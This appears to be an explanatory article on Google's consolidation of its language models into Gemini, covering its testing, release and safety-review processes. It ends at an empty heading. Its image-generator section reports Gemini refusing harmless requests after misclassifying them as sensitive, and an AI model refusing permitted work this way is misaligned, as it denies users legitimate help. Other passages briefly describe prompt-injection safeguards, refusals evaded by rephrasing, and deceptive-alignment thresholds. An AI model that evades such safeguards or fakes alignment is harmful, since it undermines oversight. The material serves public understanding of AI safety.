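# Gemini as Google's single model line for Search, Workspace, Android and Google Cloud

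## Google's separate language models before Gemini, and why one family replaced them

Gemini is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. Google released the first version in December 2023 and has since put Gemini models into its search engine, its office suite Workspace (Gmail, Docs, Sheets and others), the Android phone system, a chatbot app and Google Cloud, which rents computing services to businesses. The models come in several sizes under shared version numbers. They are large language models, meaning neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets them write, answer questions and program. They also take in images, sound and video. In 2026 the chatbot app alone had more than 950 million monthly users, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of notes to staff from Google chief executive Sundar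 Pichai and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

Products that share a model also share its faults, and they may share its launch date. A common launch date can put pressure on the people who test the model, and Google seldom publishes how long its tests last. In early 2023, by comparison, Google ran several language models side by side.

### The models of early 2023

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was the first of Google's earlier language models to reach the public as a chatbot. Google had unveiled it in 2021. On 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced Bard, a conversational service on a "lightweight" LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. The smaller model needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. Bard opened in the United States and Britain on 21 March, and Google (2023) promised in a press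 release that day to update it with more capable models over time.

The update took about seven weeks. On 10 May, at its annual I/O conference, Google announced PaLM 2, its main large language model until Gemini replaced it. Hsiao (2023) wrote in *What's ahead for Bard* that Bard had "recently moved" to the new model. PaLM 2 came in four sizes, Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, and Gecko was small enough to run offline on a phone. Ghahramani (2023) reported in *Introducing PaLM 2* that more than 25 products and features used the model, including the writing tools in Gmail and Docs and an assistant for cloud customers. Google sold its assistants for Workspace and Google Cloud under the name Duet AI.

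Many of these products ran versions of PaLM 2 that Google's engineers had fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower body of material. Manyika and Dean (2023), in *Google Research at I/O 2023*, described Codey, fine-tuned on source code, and Med-PaLM 2, a medical version that scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third version, Sec-PaLM, analysed malicious scripts.

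Search had its own model, the Multitask Unified Model (MUM), which dated from 2021. Google used it in dozens of Search features to interpret queries and organise results. In May 2023, Google began the Search Generative Experience (SGE), an experiment with generated answers. SGE ran on an advanced version of MUM together with PaLM 2, according to *A new way to search with generative AI* (Venkatachary, 2023).

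DeepMind, meanwhile, was building language models in London. Google had bought the laboratory in 2014, but it stayed largely independent, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*. It had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), then the smaller and better Chinchilla, and in 2022 it presented a test chatbot, Sparrow. None of them became the model behind Bard or SGE, but Google did use ideas from this work. Chinchilla's main lesson was how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training text, and Manyika and Dean listed this "compute-optimal scaling" among the advances behind PaLM 2.

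### What several lines cost

A language model's largest cost comes at the start, in one long training run that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Two teams that each want a top model need two such runs, and chips used for one are not available for the other. Pichai wrote in February 2023 that the scale of the largest AI computations was doubling every six months. At that rate, a company that splits its chips evenly between two teams leaves both about six months behind a rival of equal size that uses all its chips on one model. This crude estimate ignores what the teams can learn from each other's different approaches, and Google's executives gave no figure of their own in the statements that explain the change.

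Each additional model means more tuning and testing, since a test result holds only for the version tested. For SGE alone, Venkatachary described independent raters whose scores fed back into training, studies of broad sets of queries and closer studies of risky ones, and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find where it fails. The team also trained SGE for narrow tasks, such as finding good web pages that support the generated text.

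A single model family saves only part of this work. Bard and SGE both used PaLM 2 in mid-2023, but Google wanted them to behave differently. Bard's engineers used human feedback to make it a better conversation partner. SGE's engineers deliberately made it less conversational, because they had found that fluent, human-sounding answers contained more errors and that human evaluators trusted those answers more and caught fewer of the mistakes. They also trained SGE not to speak in the first person. With a shared base model, a company can train and test that model only once, but it still has to do separate work on each product, as Google does for Gemini.

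One safety advantage of separate lines was that a flaw in LaMDA could affect Bard without affecting the MUM features in Search. PaLM 2 had already weakened that protection before Gemini existed. Google announced more than 25 uses of PaLM 2 on the day it introduced the model, though some were previews or sign-up experiments.

### Google's reasons for one family

On 20 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI team inside its research division, to form Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a memo to staff, Hassabis (2023) argued that building more capable AI "safely and responsibly" required greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decisions, and that the new unit would combine the two groups' talent with Google's computing power. The Decoder cites a March report by the news site The Information that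 the two teams had already joined forces on a secret project, Gemini. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

Google's second reason was that it could deploy Gemini across its products, applications and devices. In May 2023, while Gemini was still in training, Ghahramani wrote that it would come in various sizes for this purpose. PaLM 2 already did this for text, but Gemini handled text, images and sound in one network. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, explained that developers had usually trained separate components for each and then stitched them together, and that the resulting models could describe a picture but struggled with harder reasoning about it. Google trained Gemini on all of these from the start. The first generation had three sizes: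 Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use and Nano for phones.

Google then renamed its products to match its models. On 8 February 2024 it renamed the Bard chatbot Gemini and announced that Duet AI would take the same name. Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, wrote that Bard's mission had always been to give direct access to Google's models and that the name should reflect that. Pichai told CNBC that users were "actually talking directly to the underlying Gemini model", in remarks reprinted in CDO Magazine's *Why did Google rename Bard to Gemini*. Google's *The next chapter of our Gemini era* used the name for a whole ecosystem of products and developer tools. "Gemini" can now mean a model, a chatbot or a button in Gmail, which makes it harder to tell from a headline where a fault lies.

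Google finished the reorganisation that April by moving the remaining model-building teams in Google Research into Google DeepMind. Two months earlier, it had withdrawn the chatbot's image generator over historically inaccurate pictures of people. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that the move would simplify development by "concentrating compute-intensive model building in one place" and give each product division a single point of access to the models. This was the closest Google came to stating the drawback of parallel model lines. The same note announced that Google Research's Responsible AI teams would also join Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people who built the models. It also described standard launch requirements for AI features and more spending on red-teaming.

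Google said both the 2023 merger and the 2024 reshuffle were meant to speed up its work, and Pichai said the reshuffle would improve "velocity and execution". Faster development need not mean less testing, because one well-staffed team examining one model can test it more thoroughly than several teams each examining their own. But the same arrangement makes every product depend on one model's schedule, and neither memo includes a commitment on how long testing should last.

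### The replacement, product by product

Google changed models, changed names and closed old interfaces at different times, so a single date rarely covers a product.

| Product | Earlier model | When Gemini took over |
|---|---|---|
| Bard chatbot | LaMDA from March 2023, PaLM 2 by 10 May 2023 | 6 December 2023, in English first |
| Generated answers in Search (SGE) | MUM and PaLM 2 | Experiments under way by 6 December 2023; full switch undated |
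| Workspace assistant (Duet AI) | PaLM 2 | New name on 21 February 2024; change of model undated |
| Google Cloud assistant (Duet AI) | PaLM 2 | Launch under the Gemini name in April 2024 |
| Coding assistant (Duet AI for Developers) | Codey, a version of PaLM 2 | 9 April 2024 |
| Interface for independent developers (PaLM API) | PaLM and PaLM 2 | Gemini available from 13 December 2023; PaLM closed on 15 August 2024 |
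| Vertex AI, for business customers | PaLM 2 and Codey | Gemini available from 13 December 2023; PaLM retired on 21 April 2025 |

Bard's move to Gemini is the best documented. On 6 December 2023, *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023) announced that Bard would use a specially tuned version of Gemini Pro for English speakers in more than 170 countries and territories, with Europe to follow. By February 2024, when Google renamed Bard as Gemini, Gemini Pro answered in over 40 languages. Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone also began to run Gemini Nano on 6 December, using it to summarise voice recordings and suggest replies to messages.

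Google brought Gemini to Search with less publicity. In their December announcement, Pichai and Hassabis said only that Google had started experimenting with Gemini in SGE, where it cut the delay before an answer by 40% for English-language searches in the United States. They promised Gemini in Search within "the coming months". In May 2024 Google released generated answers to the wider American public as AI Overviews, using a Gemini model customised for Search.

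Pappu (2024), in *New ways Google Workspace customers can use Gemini*, announced on 21 February that Duet AI for Workspace was now Gemini for Workspace and that existing customers would move to the new plan automatically. A new standalone chat ran on Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Pappu did not give the date when the older features, such as the "Help me write" button in Gmail and Docs, stopped using PaLM 2, so they may not have changed models on the day of the rename.

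The cloud assistants followed in April at Google's Cloud Next conference, where Google Cloud (2024) presented Gemini for Google Cloud as a new generation of assistants. *Ushering in a new era for app developers* (Monroy, 2024) introduced Gemini Code Assist on 9 April as the successor to Duet AI for Developers. According to the trade report *Google Showcases New Generative AI Coding Assistants to Take on GitHub Copilot* (2024), Code Assist used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

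Outside customers needed more time to switch than Google's own teams, because they had built software on the old models. Google had offered PaLM through two application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs send requests to the model. According to TechRadar's *The party is over for developers looking for AI freebies*, Google deprecated the first, the PaLM API for independent developers, in February 2024. A deprecated service still works, but its owner advises against relying on it. Google shut the API down on 15 August, after which developers could no longer prompt PaLM, tune new versions or run versions they had already tuned (Google, 2024).

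That notice exempted Vertex AI, where PaLM remained available for eight more months. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* gives 21 April 2025 as the retirement date for three PaLM-era models, text-bison, chat-bison and code-gecko. Google Cloud had earlier warned customers that the date would be 9 April, but the lifecycle list is the better record because it lists the models as already retired. Google also retired Gemini 1.0 Pro, the first Gemini model on Vertex AI, on 21 April.

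Technical gaps help to explain the long overlap. Google Cloud's Japanese-language migration guide, *Vertex AI の PaLM API から Gemini API に移行する*, listed differences between the two families. Gemini used different categories for unsafe content and structured its responses differently. It could not yet complete code as a programmer typed, so Google sent customers who needed that feature back to code-gecko. The guide also told customers to check the new model's responses, so they had to do some of the retesting themselves.

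### The lines that stayed separate

"One family" refers to Google's general-purpose language models and has never covered everything Google builds. The clearest exception is Gemma, a series of small open models that anyone can download and run themselves. Google makes them from the same research and technology as Gemini but releases them under their own name and numbering. In 2026, Pichai put Gemma's total at more than 900 million downloads. On 3 April that year, Google also added a Gemma 4 model to its cloud catalogue, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. Google can withdraw a Gemini model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded.

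Embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings, also kept their own names on Vertex AI. One of them, textembedding-gecko@003, was due to stay in service until 24 May 2025, a month after the PaLM chat models were retired.

Gemini has taken over the most work from Google's separate models in images and video. In May 2023 Google had separate model lines for images (Imagen), video (Phenaki), speech (Chirp) and music (MusicLM). Google's *AI Timeline* still lists the video model Veo 3 and the music model Lyria 3 under their own names. Image generation has largely moved to Gemini. Google's Nano Banana image generator began as a capability of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and later versions run on Gemini 3 models. Video began to follow in 2026 with Gemini Omni Flash, a model meant to produce any kind of output from any kind of input, beginning with video.

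## How one Gemini model is adapted, tested and approved for different products

After pretraining, a Gemini model can continue a piece of text but is a poor assistant. Several Google teams change it before it answers users in Gmail or Search, and each change makes it slightly different from the version the previous team tested.

### From a trained model to a product

A product team starts by choosing a model size. Larger models usually reason better, while smaller ones answer sooner and cost less to run. In December 2026 Google charged developers $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from Gemini 4 Carbon and $7.50 from Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's changelog. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost a developer $20,000 with Carbon and $7,500 with Hydrogen. Google's own running costs differ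 from these prices, but with billions of search queries to answer, it has the same reason to use a small model wherever one is good enough.

Engineers can make a good small model by distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". Google made the first Gemini Nano this way, and later Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro. In ordinary training, a network learns only from the next word in the text, such as "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". A teacher model supplies a probability for every possible word, perhaps 90% for Canberra and 6% for Sydney, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. Engineers can also have the teacher generate millions of answers and train the student on those. The student usually performs better than a network of the same size trained only on raw text.

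A smaller "student" model trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model can pick up the teacher's mistakes. It may also lose some of the teacher's rarer behaviors, such as refusing dangerous requests that are worded unusually. A good safety result for the teacher makes a good result for the student more likely, but testers still have to check the student.

Post-training then turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Google uses both methods to teach its models its content rules, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), an annual account of its responsible AI work. Post-training may be done for all products or for just one. In October 2024 Google moved the Gemini app team into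 Google DeepMind. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) told staff that the move would speed up deployment of new models in the app and make post-training more efficient. Each post-training run produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model that earlier tests did not cover.

Google has used customised versions of Gemini in Search since AI Overviews began in 2024, and it built AI Mode, the conversational part of Search, on another. It has published little about how these versions differ from the models it offers developers. The best evidence comes from the earlier Search Generative Experience, which Google's engineers trained to find supporting web pages and made less conversational than Bard. Google probably adapts Gemini for Search in similar ways. If so, test results for the developer version do not necessarily apply to the version in Search, even when Google announces both on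 the same day under the same version number.

Each product then adds software around the model. Retrieval software fetches material for the model, such as web pages in Search and messages in Gmail. Product engineers write system instructions, which the model receives before the user's words. Some of these instructions apply only in certain situations. Filters block or redirect harmful requests and answers.

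Google added several safeguards to Chrome because Gemini can carry out tasks on websites there. It built a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action Gemini proposes and can veto it. Other software restricts Gemini to data the task needs, and a classifier checks every page for indirect prompt injection, hidden instructions that an AI system might wrongly obey. The user has to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. These safeguards are not part of Gemini, so a company that rents the same model for its own browser tool does not get them.

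### One review for the model, another for each application

Google approves models and applications separately. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum decides on model releases. For applications that use those models, Google relies on its internal launch management system, central reviews by risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of application. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members makes recommendations on long-term risks but, by Google's description, does not approve individual launches.

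The model review is the natural place to catch faults that Gemini would have in any product, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, a tendency to flatter users, and refusals that users can get around by rephrasing the question. Finding these faults takes specialists. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

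Model reviewers find it much harder to spot faults that depend on what a product feeds the model. A model that summarises documents faithfully will still mislead people if the retrieval software gives it an outdated one. A hidden instruction matters far more in a product that can read private email than in a plain chat window, though several products may share the underlying weakness. Mistakes also spread differently in a summary above search results, which people may read without asking for it, than in a chatbot they chose to open.

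Application reviewers can look at retrieval, permissions, layout and audience. For example, they can check whether the added safeguards for users under 18 work. Some products also need new test methods. Personal Intelligence lets the Gemini app and AI Mode draw on a user's own data, so its answers differ from person to person. To test it, Google set up a Novel AI Testing team, which designed evaluations that take each user's context into account.

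An application team would struggle to discover that a model has become good at writing malicious code, because that takes expertise and computing time that a team working on a calendar feature, for example, does not have. A product's filters can also hide a model fault during testing, and the fault may then appear in another product with weaker filters. Google names no forum responsible for assessing the combined effect of one fault across all the products that share a model, though its central risk experts may do so in practice.

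Outside these reviews, Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 manual exercises in 2025, covering text, images, audio, video and software agents. This figure does not measure how long any model or product was tested before launch.

### Release stages, and who can wait for the next version

Google labels models by stage of release as experimental, preview or generally available. It warns developers that experimental models are not for production use, that it may swap one for another without notice, and that it does not guarantee any of them will become stable. It says it releases them partly to collect feedback and show how quickly it innovates. Preview models are more settled, though Google may still change or withdraw them. Google supports generally available models for use in finished products.

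Some models never reach general availability. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro for developers as a preview on 18 November 2025, announced its closure on 26 February 2026 and shut it down on 9 March. Google then pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also a preview. Other models skip the early stages. The 2026 developer changelog lists no preview for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash, which all became generally available within about six weeks.

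Businesses that rent Gemini through Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, long called Vertex AI, can choose a version and keep it until Google retires it. Google Cloud announces a stable version's retirement date once the next stable version is out, blocks new access one month before that date, and after retirement returns an error to any program that still requests the old version. The first stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro lasted a year, from 24 May 2024 to 24 May 2025. Google sometimes postpones a retirement, as in September 2026, when it moved that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

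A cloud customer can also give up this control by using an alias, a general name that always points to the latest stable version. The customer then gets improvements automatically, but may also get changes it has not tested. Google Cloud advises customers to test every critical feature before moving to a new model.

Developers who use the Gemini API, Google's channel for smaller users and independent programmers, have less protection. On 18 September 2026 Google told them that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and from 1 December it sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot. Developers had to rewrite some programs because the newer model no longer accepted certain settings. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August 2026, but Google deprecated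 it eight weeks later, on 8 October, and redirected requests to 3.8 Flash.

People who use Google Search cannot choose which version of Gemini writes the summary above the results. Google chooses the version and can replace it on its own servers at any time. The Gemini app can also change without notice. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, the app did not signal the change, 9to5Google (2025) reported. Google can limit the damage from a bad update by introducing it gradually. It also expands models and products worldwide in phases to allow time for safety work in different languages and regions. But users cannot test a new version in advance or postpone the update, so all the checking has to happen inside Google.

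### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets further rules for Google's most capable models. It was first published in May 2024, and the current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. The framework covers only risks of significant or severe harm. Google's other safety practices cover problems such as a wrong answer about tax in Search or an email summary that omits the main point.

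Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels". Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way if Google added no safeguards. The misuse levels cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Two further levels concern AI research. A model reaches the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm.

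Google commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Testers run "early warning evaluations", which measure how close the model is to each threshold. For the critical levels, Google also sets slightly lower alert thresholds, so that it has time to prepare before a model crosses the real one. Google may skip the full assessment when it releases a model to a small group of trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. The framework has no exemption for public releases labelled preview or experimental. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro such a label in March 2025, under an earlier version of the framework.

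When Google updates a model through post-training, its staff typically compare the new checkpoint with the last one that was fully assessed, looking at size, origins, the kinds of input handled and scores on general benchmarks. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and they believe the increase could undermine their reasons for accepting the risk.

Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A Search version made by post-training a Gemini model would therefore normally count as an update to that model, and would need a new full assessment only if its abilities had grown enough. Distilled models fit the definition less neatly, since a student model has its own training run but learns many of its abilities from the teacher model. Google may also apply this comparison to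 models below the frontier to decide whether they need a full assessment.

If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google treats its significant and severe risks as acceptable and can go ahead. If it reaches one, Google must develop safeguards, test how well they hold up and assess the remaining risk. An internal governance body must then find that risk acceptable before Google releases the model to outside users. For a critical level, the developers must also supply a safety case, a reasoned argument that they have reduced the risk far enough. The reviewers may consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little danger. Google acknowledges that these decisions often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

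Earlier versions of the framework covered less. The first listed thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. Version 2.0, from 4 February 2025, added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Google published it a week before an international AI summit in Paris, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 22 September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It still treated misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting it. Version 3.1 combined misalignment with AI research and gave it a tracked level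 with explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new levels and stronger security, but called the governance section thin and criticised Google's reliance on its own judgment. The criticism is fair, since Google decides both when a model has changed enough to need new tests and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also sets no minimum length for testing, so Google can comply on a short timetable as long as it completes the assessment before release.

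### What a shared launch date does to the timetable

Google does not publish its testing times, so this example uses invented numbers to show the effect of a day-one launch, in which a product gets a new model on the day the model is released. Suppose that testing a new model takes four weeks, testing one product that uses it takes six, and neither can start until engineers deliver a checkpoint.

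If Google works in sequence, the model team tests in weeks 1 to 4, Google releases the model to developers, and the product team then tests it in weeks 5 to 10. For a day-one launch, both teams start in week 1. The model tests end after week 4 and the product tests after week 6, when Google can launch everything together. Both teams still get their full testing time, and the product gets the model four weeks sooner, but developers get it two weeks later. Executives who want the model out sooner therefore have a reason to ask whether the product tests could also take four weeks.

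A fault found late does more damage. Suppose the model team discovers in week 4 that the model will explain something dangerous if a user asks in the right way. Engineers spend weeks 5 and 6 on more post-training and deliver a new checkpoint on the day the product team finishes testing. The product team now has six weeks of results for a checkpoint that Google will not launch.

| Invented schedule | Model tests of the launched checkpoint | Product tests of the launched checkpoint | Product launch |
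|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no fault | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–10 | End of week 10 |
| In parallel, no fault | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 1–6 | End of week 6 |
| In sequence, fault in week 4 | Weeks 7–10 | Weeks 11–16 | End of week 16 |
| In parallel, fault in week 4, all tests repeated | Weeks 7–10 | Weeks 7–12 | End of week 12 |
| In parallel, fault in week 4, launch date kept | None | None | End of week 6 |

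Even when the teams repeat every test, parallel testing is four weeks faster than testing in sequence in this example. But parallel testing becomes dangerous when the launch date is fixed. If Google has already booked a conference for the end of week 6, repeating all the tests would delay the launch by six weeks, so the teams are tempted to treat the old results as good enough.

Some of the earlier test results may still be valid. A small change to the model's refusals could leave most of its behaviour unchanged, and tests of permissions or page layout hardly depend on the checkpoint. Automated tests are quick to repeat but attacks by human testers take longer, so a sensible team would rerun a selection. Choosing which tests to rerun is hard because post-training has side effects. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous chemistry questions may also start refusing ordinary questions about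 household cleaners, which would matter a good deal in Search. The framework's comparison after post-training would probably miss this, because it checks for new abilities and the model has gained none.

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. A customer who began six weeks of tests on 3.6 Flash the day it came out would have finished on 1 September, one day before 3.8 Flash came out. Google's own product teams are better placed because they can get checkpoints before the public does, but they too must choose between finishing tests on an old version and starting again on a new one.

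### The case for testing one model for everyone

A shared model also saves work. Using the same invented numbers, suppose five products each have their own language model. Each model needs four team-weeks of testing and each product needs six team-weeks of work, for a total of 50. If the products share one model, the total falls to 34, with four for the model and 30 for the products. Google could use the 16 saved team-weeks to test the shared model, which would then get 20 team-weeks of testing instead of four. Five teams working in parallel would still finish that testing in four weeks.

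Thorough testing matters most for the dangers that are hardest to test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has chapters on weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, resistance to attempts to get around safeguards, and loss of human control, with sections on outside testing for several of them. Google could hardly repeat an examination on that scale for separate Gmail, Search and phone models, and neither could the outside evaluators, since few organisations can do this work and each has limited staff. If Google still ran several model lines, it would probably test the less prominent models much less thoroughly.

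Repairs can spread in the same way. Google reported that in its evaluations Gemini 3 was less sycophantic, more resistant to prompt injection and better protected against cyber misuse. Every product that adopts the model starts with those gains, whereas separate model lines would each need their own training to achieve them. A shared model also gives Google more chances to notice faults. A problem that users report in one product can lead to a repair that helps all the others, and if Gemini fails in every product at once, Google has only one model to repair.

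How quickly a repair reaches users depends on how each product releases new models. Google can give Search users a corrected model within hours, without asking them to do anything. A cloud customer can stay on an older version while it tests a new one, but it keeps the older version's faults until it switches. A repaired model is also a new checkpoint, so each product team has to decide how much to retest before accepting it. That decision is easier when nobody has announced a release date.

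Whether sharing a model improves testing therefore depends on how a company uses the time it saves. In the five-product example, Google could use the 16 saved team-weeks to test the model five times as thoroughly, or it could keep model testing at four weeks and move the testers to the next release.

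## Gemini 1.0 in the Bard chatbot and the image generator withdrawn in February 2024

Google moved the date of its first Gemini launch three times in late 2023, then met a December date by releasing only the smaller models. Its sales staff had told some cloud customers and business partners to expect Gemini by November, then told them to wait until the first quarter of 2024, according to The Information. The delay was awkward because Google's cloud growth was slowing while that of Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's technology, was speeding up. The trade site UC Today's *Google Delays Launch of GPT-4 Rival Gemini* (2023) cited doubt about whether Gemini could match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as one factor in the delay.

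Google had planned to unveil Gemini at events for politicians and policymakers in California, New York and Washington in the week of 4 December, according to Li in *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January*. Pichai cancelled them after the company found that Gemini did not reliably handle some non-English questions, a person with knowledge of the decision told The Information, and the debut moved to January. By 4 December Google was instead preparing an online preview for that week. The reporters noted that a preview could ease pressure from investors who wanted proof that Google could catch OpenAI. Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December.

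### What Google released, and when

| Date | Product | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2023 | Bard | A tuned Gemini Pro for text prompts in English, in more than 170 countries and territories, with Europe to follow |
| 6 December 2023 | Pixel 8 Pro phone | Gemini Nano, for summaries of recordings and suggested replies to messages |
| 13 December 2023 | AI Studio and Vertex AI | Gemini Pro, and a version that also accepts images; both answer only in text |
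| 1 February 2024 | Bard | Gemini Pro in more than 40 languages; image generation in English |
| 8 February 2024 | Gemini app, until then called Bard | Gemini Ultra, for paying subscribers |
| 15 February 2024 | Vertex AI | Gemini 1.0 Pro in general availability; Ultra for approved customers |

Only two products had Gemini on the first day, and one of the two phone features, suggested replies, was still a developer preview (Rakowski, 2023, *Pixel 8 Pro*). Cloud customers got Gemini Pro a week later, sooner than Google's salespeople had told them to expect. On 13 December Google also announced two Duet AI assistants, one for software developers and one for security teams, but neither used Gemini yet (Crouse, 2023, *Google Adds Gemini Pro API to AI Studio and Vertex AI*).

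Bard's restriction to English only partly fits the report of trouble with other languages, because a week later Google offered developers the same size of model in 38 languages (Banks and Gokturk, 2023, *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro*). Google gave no reason, but the trouble may have been mainly in Ultra, which Google was still finishing, or the company may have been more willing to let developers run into it than Bard's users.

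Investors were unimpressed with the smaller release, and Google's shares fell on launch day. The Information commented that day that Gemini Pro was comparable to what OpenAI had offered a year earlier.

### What Google tested before December

Google published a technical report on Gemini alongside the announcement. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the models had received the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model so far, including tests for bias and toxicity. Google had also studied whether the models could help with cyber attacks, persuade people or act autonomously. During training, its researchers used Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of 100,000 prompts taken from the web, to check whether Gemini's output followed Google's content rules. Google promised further details "soon" and was still bringing in outside experts to look for problems its own staff had missed.

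Hsiao reported that Gemini Pro, the model most people could use, beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on six of eight standard benchmarks. Hsiao also reported that outside raters preferred Bard to other free chatbots in blind evaluations. Neither post gives the length of any test.

Google held Ultra back for safety checks, including red-teaming by outside testers, and planned to give it first to selected customers, developers and safety experts. Subscribers got it on 8 February, about nine weeks after the announcement. This was the closest Gemini 1.0 came to a visible testing period, but Google was still training the model during those weeks, so the checkpoint subscribers received may have been tested for much less time.

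### The image generator

On 1 February 2024, a week before the renaming, Google let Bard users create images from text descriptions, according to its *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The feature was free and available in most countries. It used Imagen 2, a separate image model built by Google DeepMind. Google's *Bard's latest updates* listed three safeguards, none of which concerned historical accuracy: limits on violent, offensive and sexual content, filters against pictures of named people, and a hidden watermark to mark the images as artificial.

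Google's researchers had once been much more cautious with image generators. In 2022 the team that developed the first Imagen declined to release a public demo or the code, citing harassment, misinformation and social bias, according to *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes ‘overcompensate’ for diversity* (2024), an Associated Press story in The Star. Allyn (2024) reported for NPR that after ChatGPT came out later that year, the large technology companies raced to release products they had long kept in their laboratories.

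Around 20 February, users of X began posting historically inaccurate pictures made by Gemini. A request for a German soldier in 1943 could return Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms, according to The Decoder. Other users complained of non-white popes and Viking warriors. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the soldiers. Allyn reported that Google had blocked requests for Nazis but not for a "1940s German soldier".

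Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on or just before 22 February 2024, three weeks after the feature launched. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported the pause on 22 February. Critics, many of them on the political right, saw the pictures as proof of bias inside the company, and its parent, Alphabet, lost about $90 billion in market value in the selloff.

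### Two faults in the tuning

Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president in charge of Google's search and information products, published Google's explanation on 23 February. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) traced the pictures to two faults.

The first problem came from tuning the feature to show a range of people. Image models learn from pictures on the web, and if most pictures labelled "doctor" show white men, the model will mostly draw white men. Google has users all over the world and wanted more variety in the people shown. Raghavan gave the example of a request for football players, where most users would be happy with a mixture. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a mixture is plainly wrong, such as those that specify a person's race or a historical setting.

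Raghavan did not describe the tuning. The Decoder thought that Google was probably rewriting users' requests, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT passed them to its image model, DALL-E 3. If so, Gemini might change "a doctor" to "a doctor, a South Asian woman" before Imagen 2 drew anything. A similar change to "a German soldier in 1943" would produce a false picture even though Imagen 2 followed its prompt. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* also placed the fault in this step, in Gemini's standing instructions, but noted that Google had not confirmed it. Engineers can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, but removing a behavior learned in training takes another round of training.

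The second fault, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had become far more cautious "over time" than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests after misclassifying them as sensitive. He added that Google had not meant Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group. He did not explain whether the caution grew during development, in which case a test of the final version could have found it, or after the launch on 1 February, in which case only continued testing of the live product would have.

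### Brin on testing

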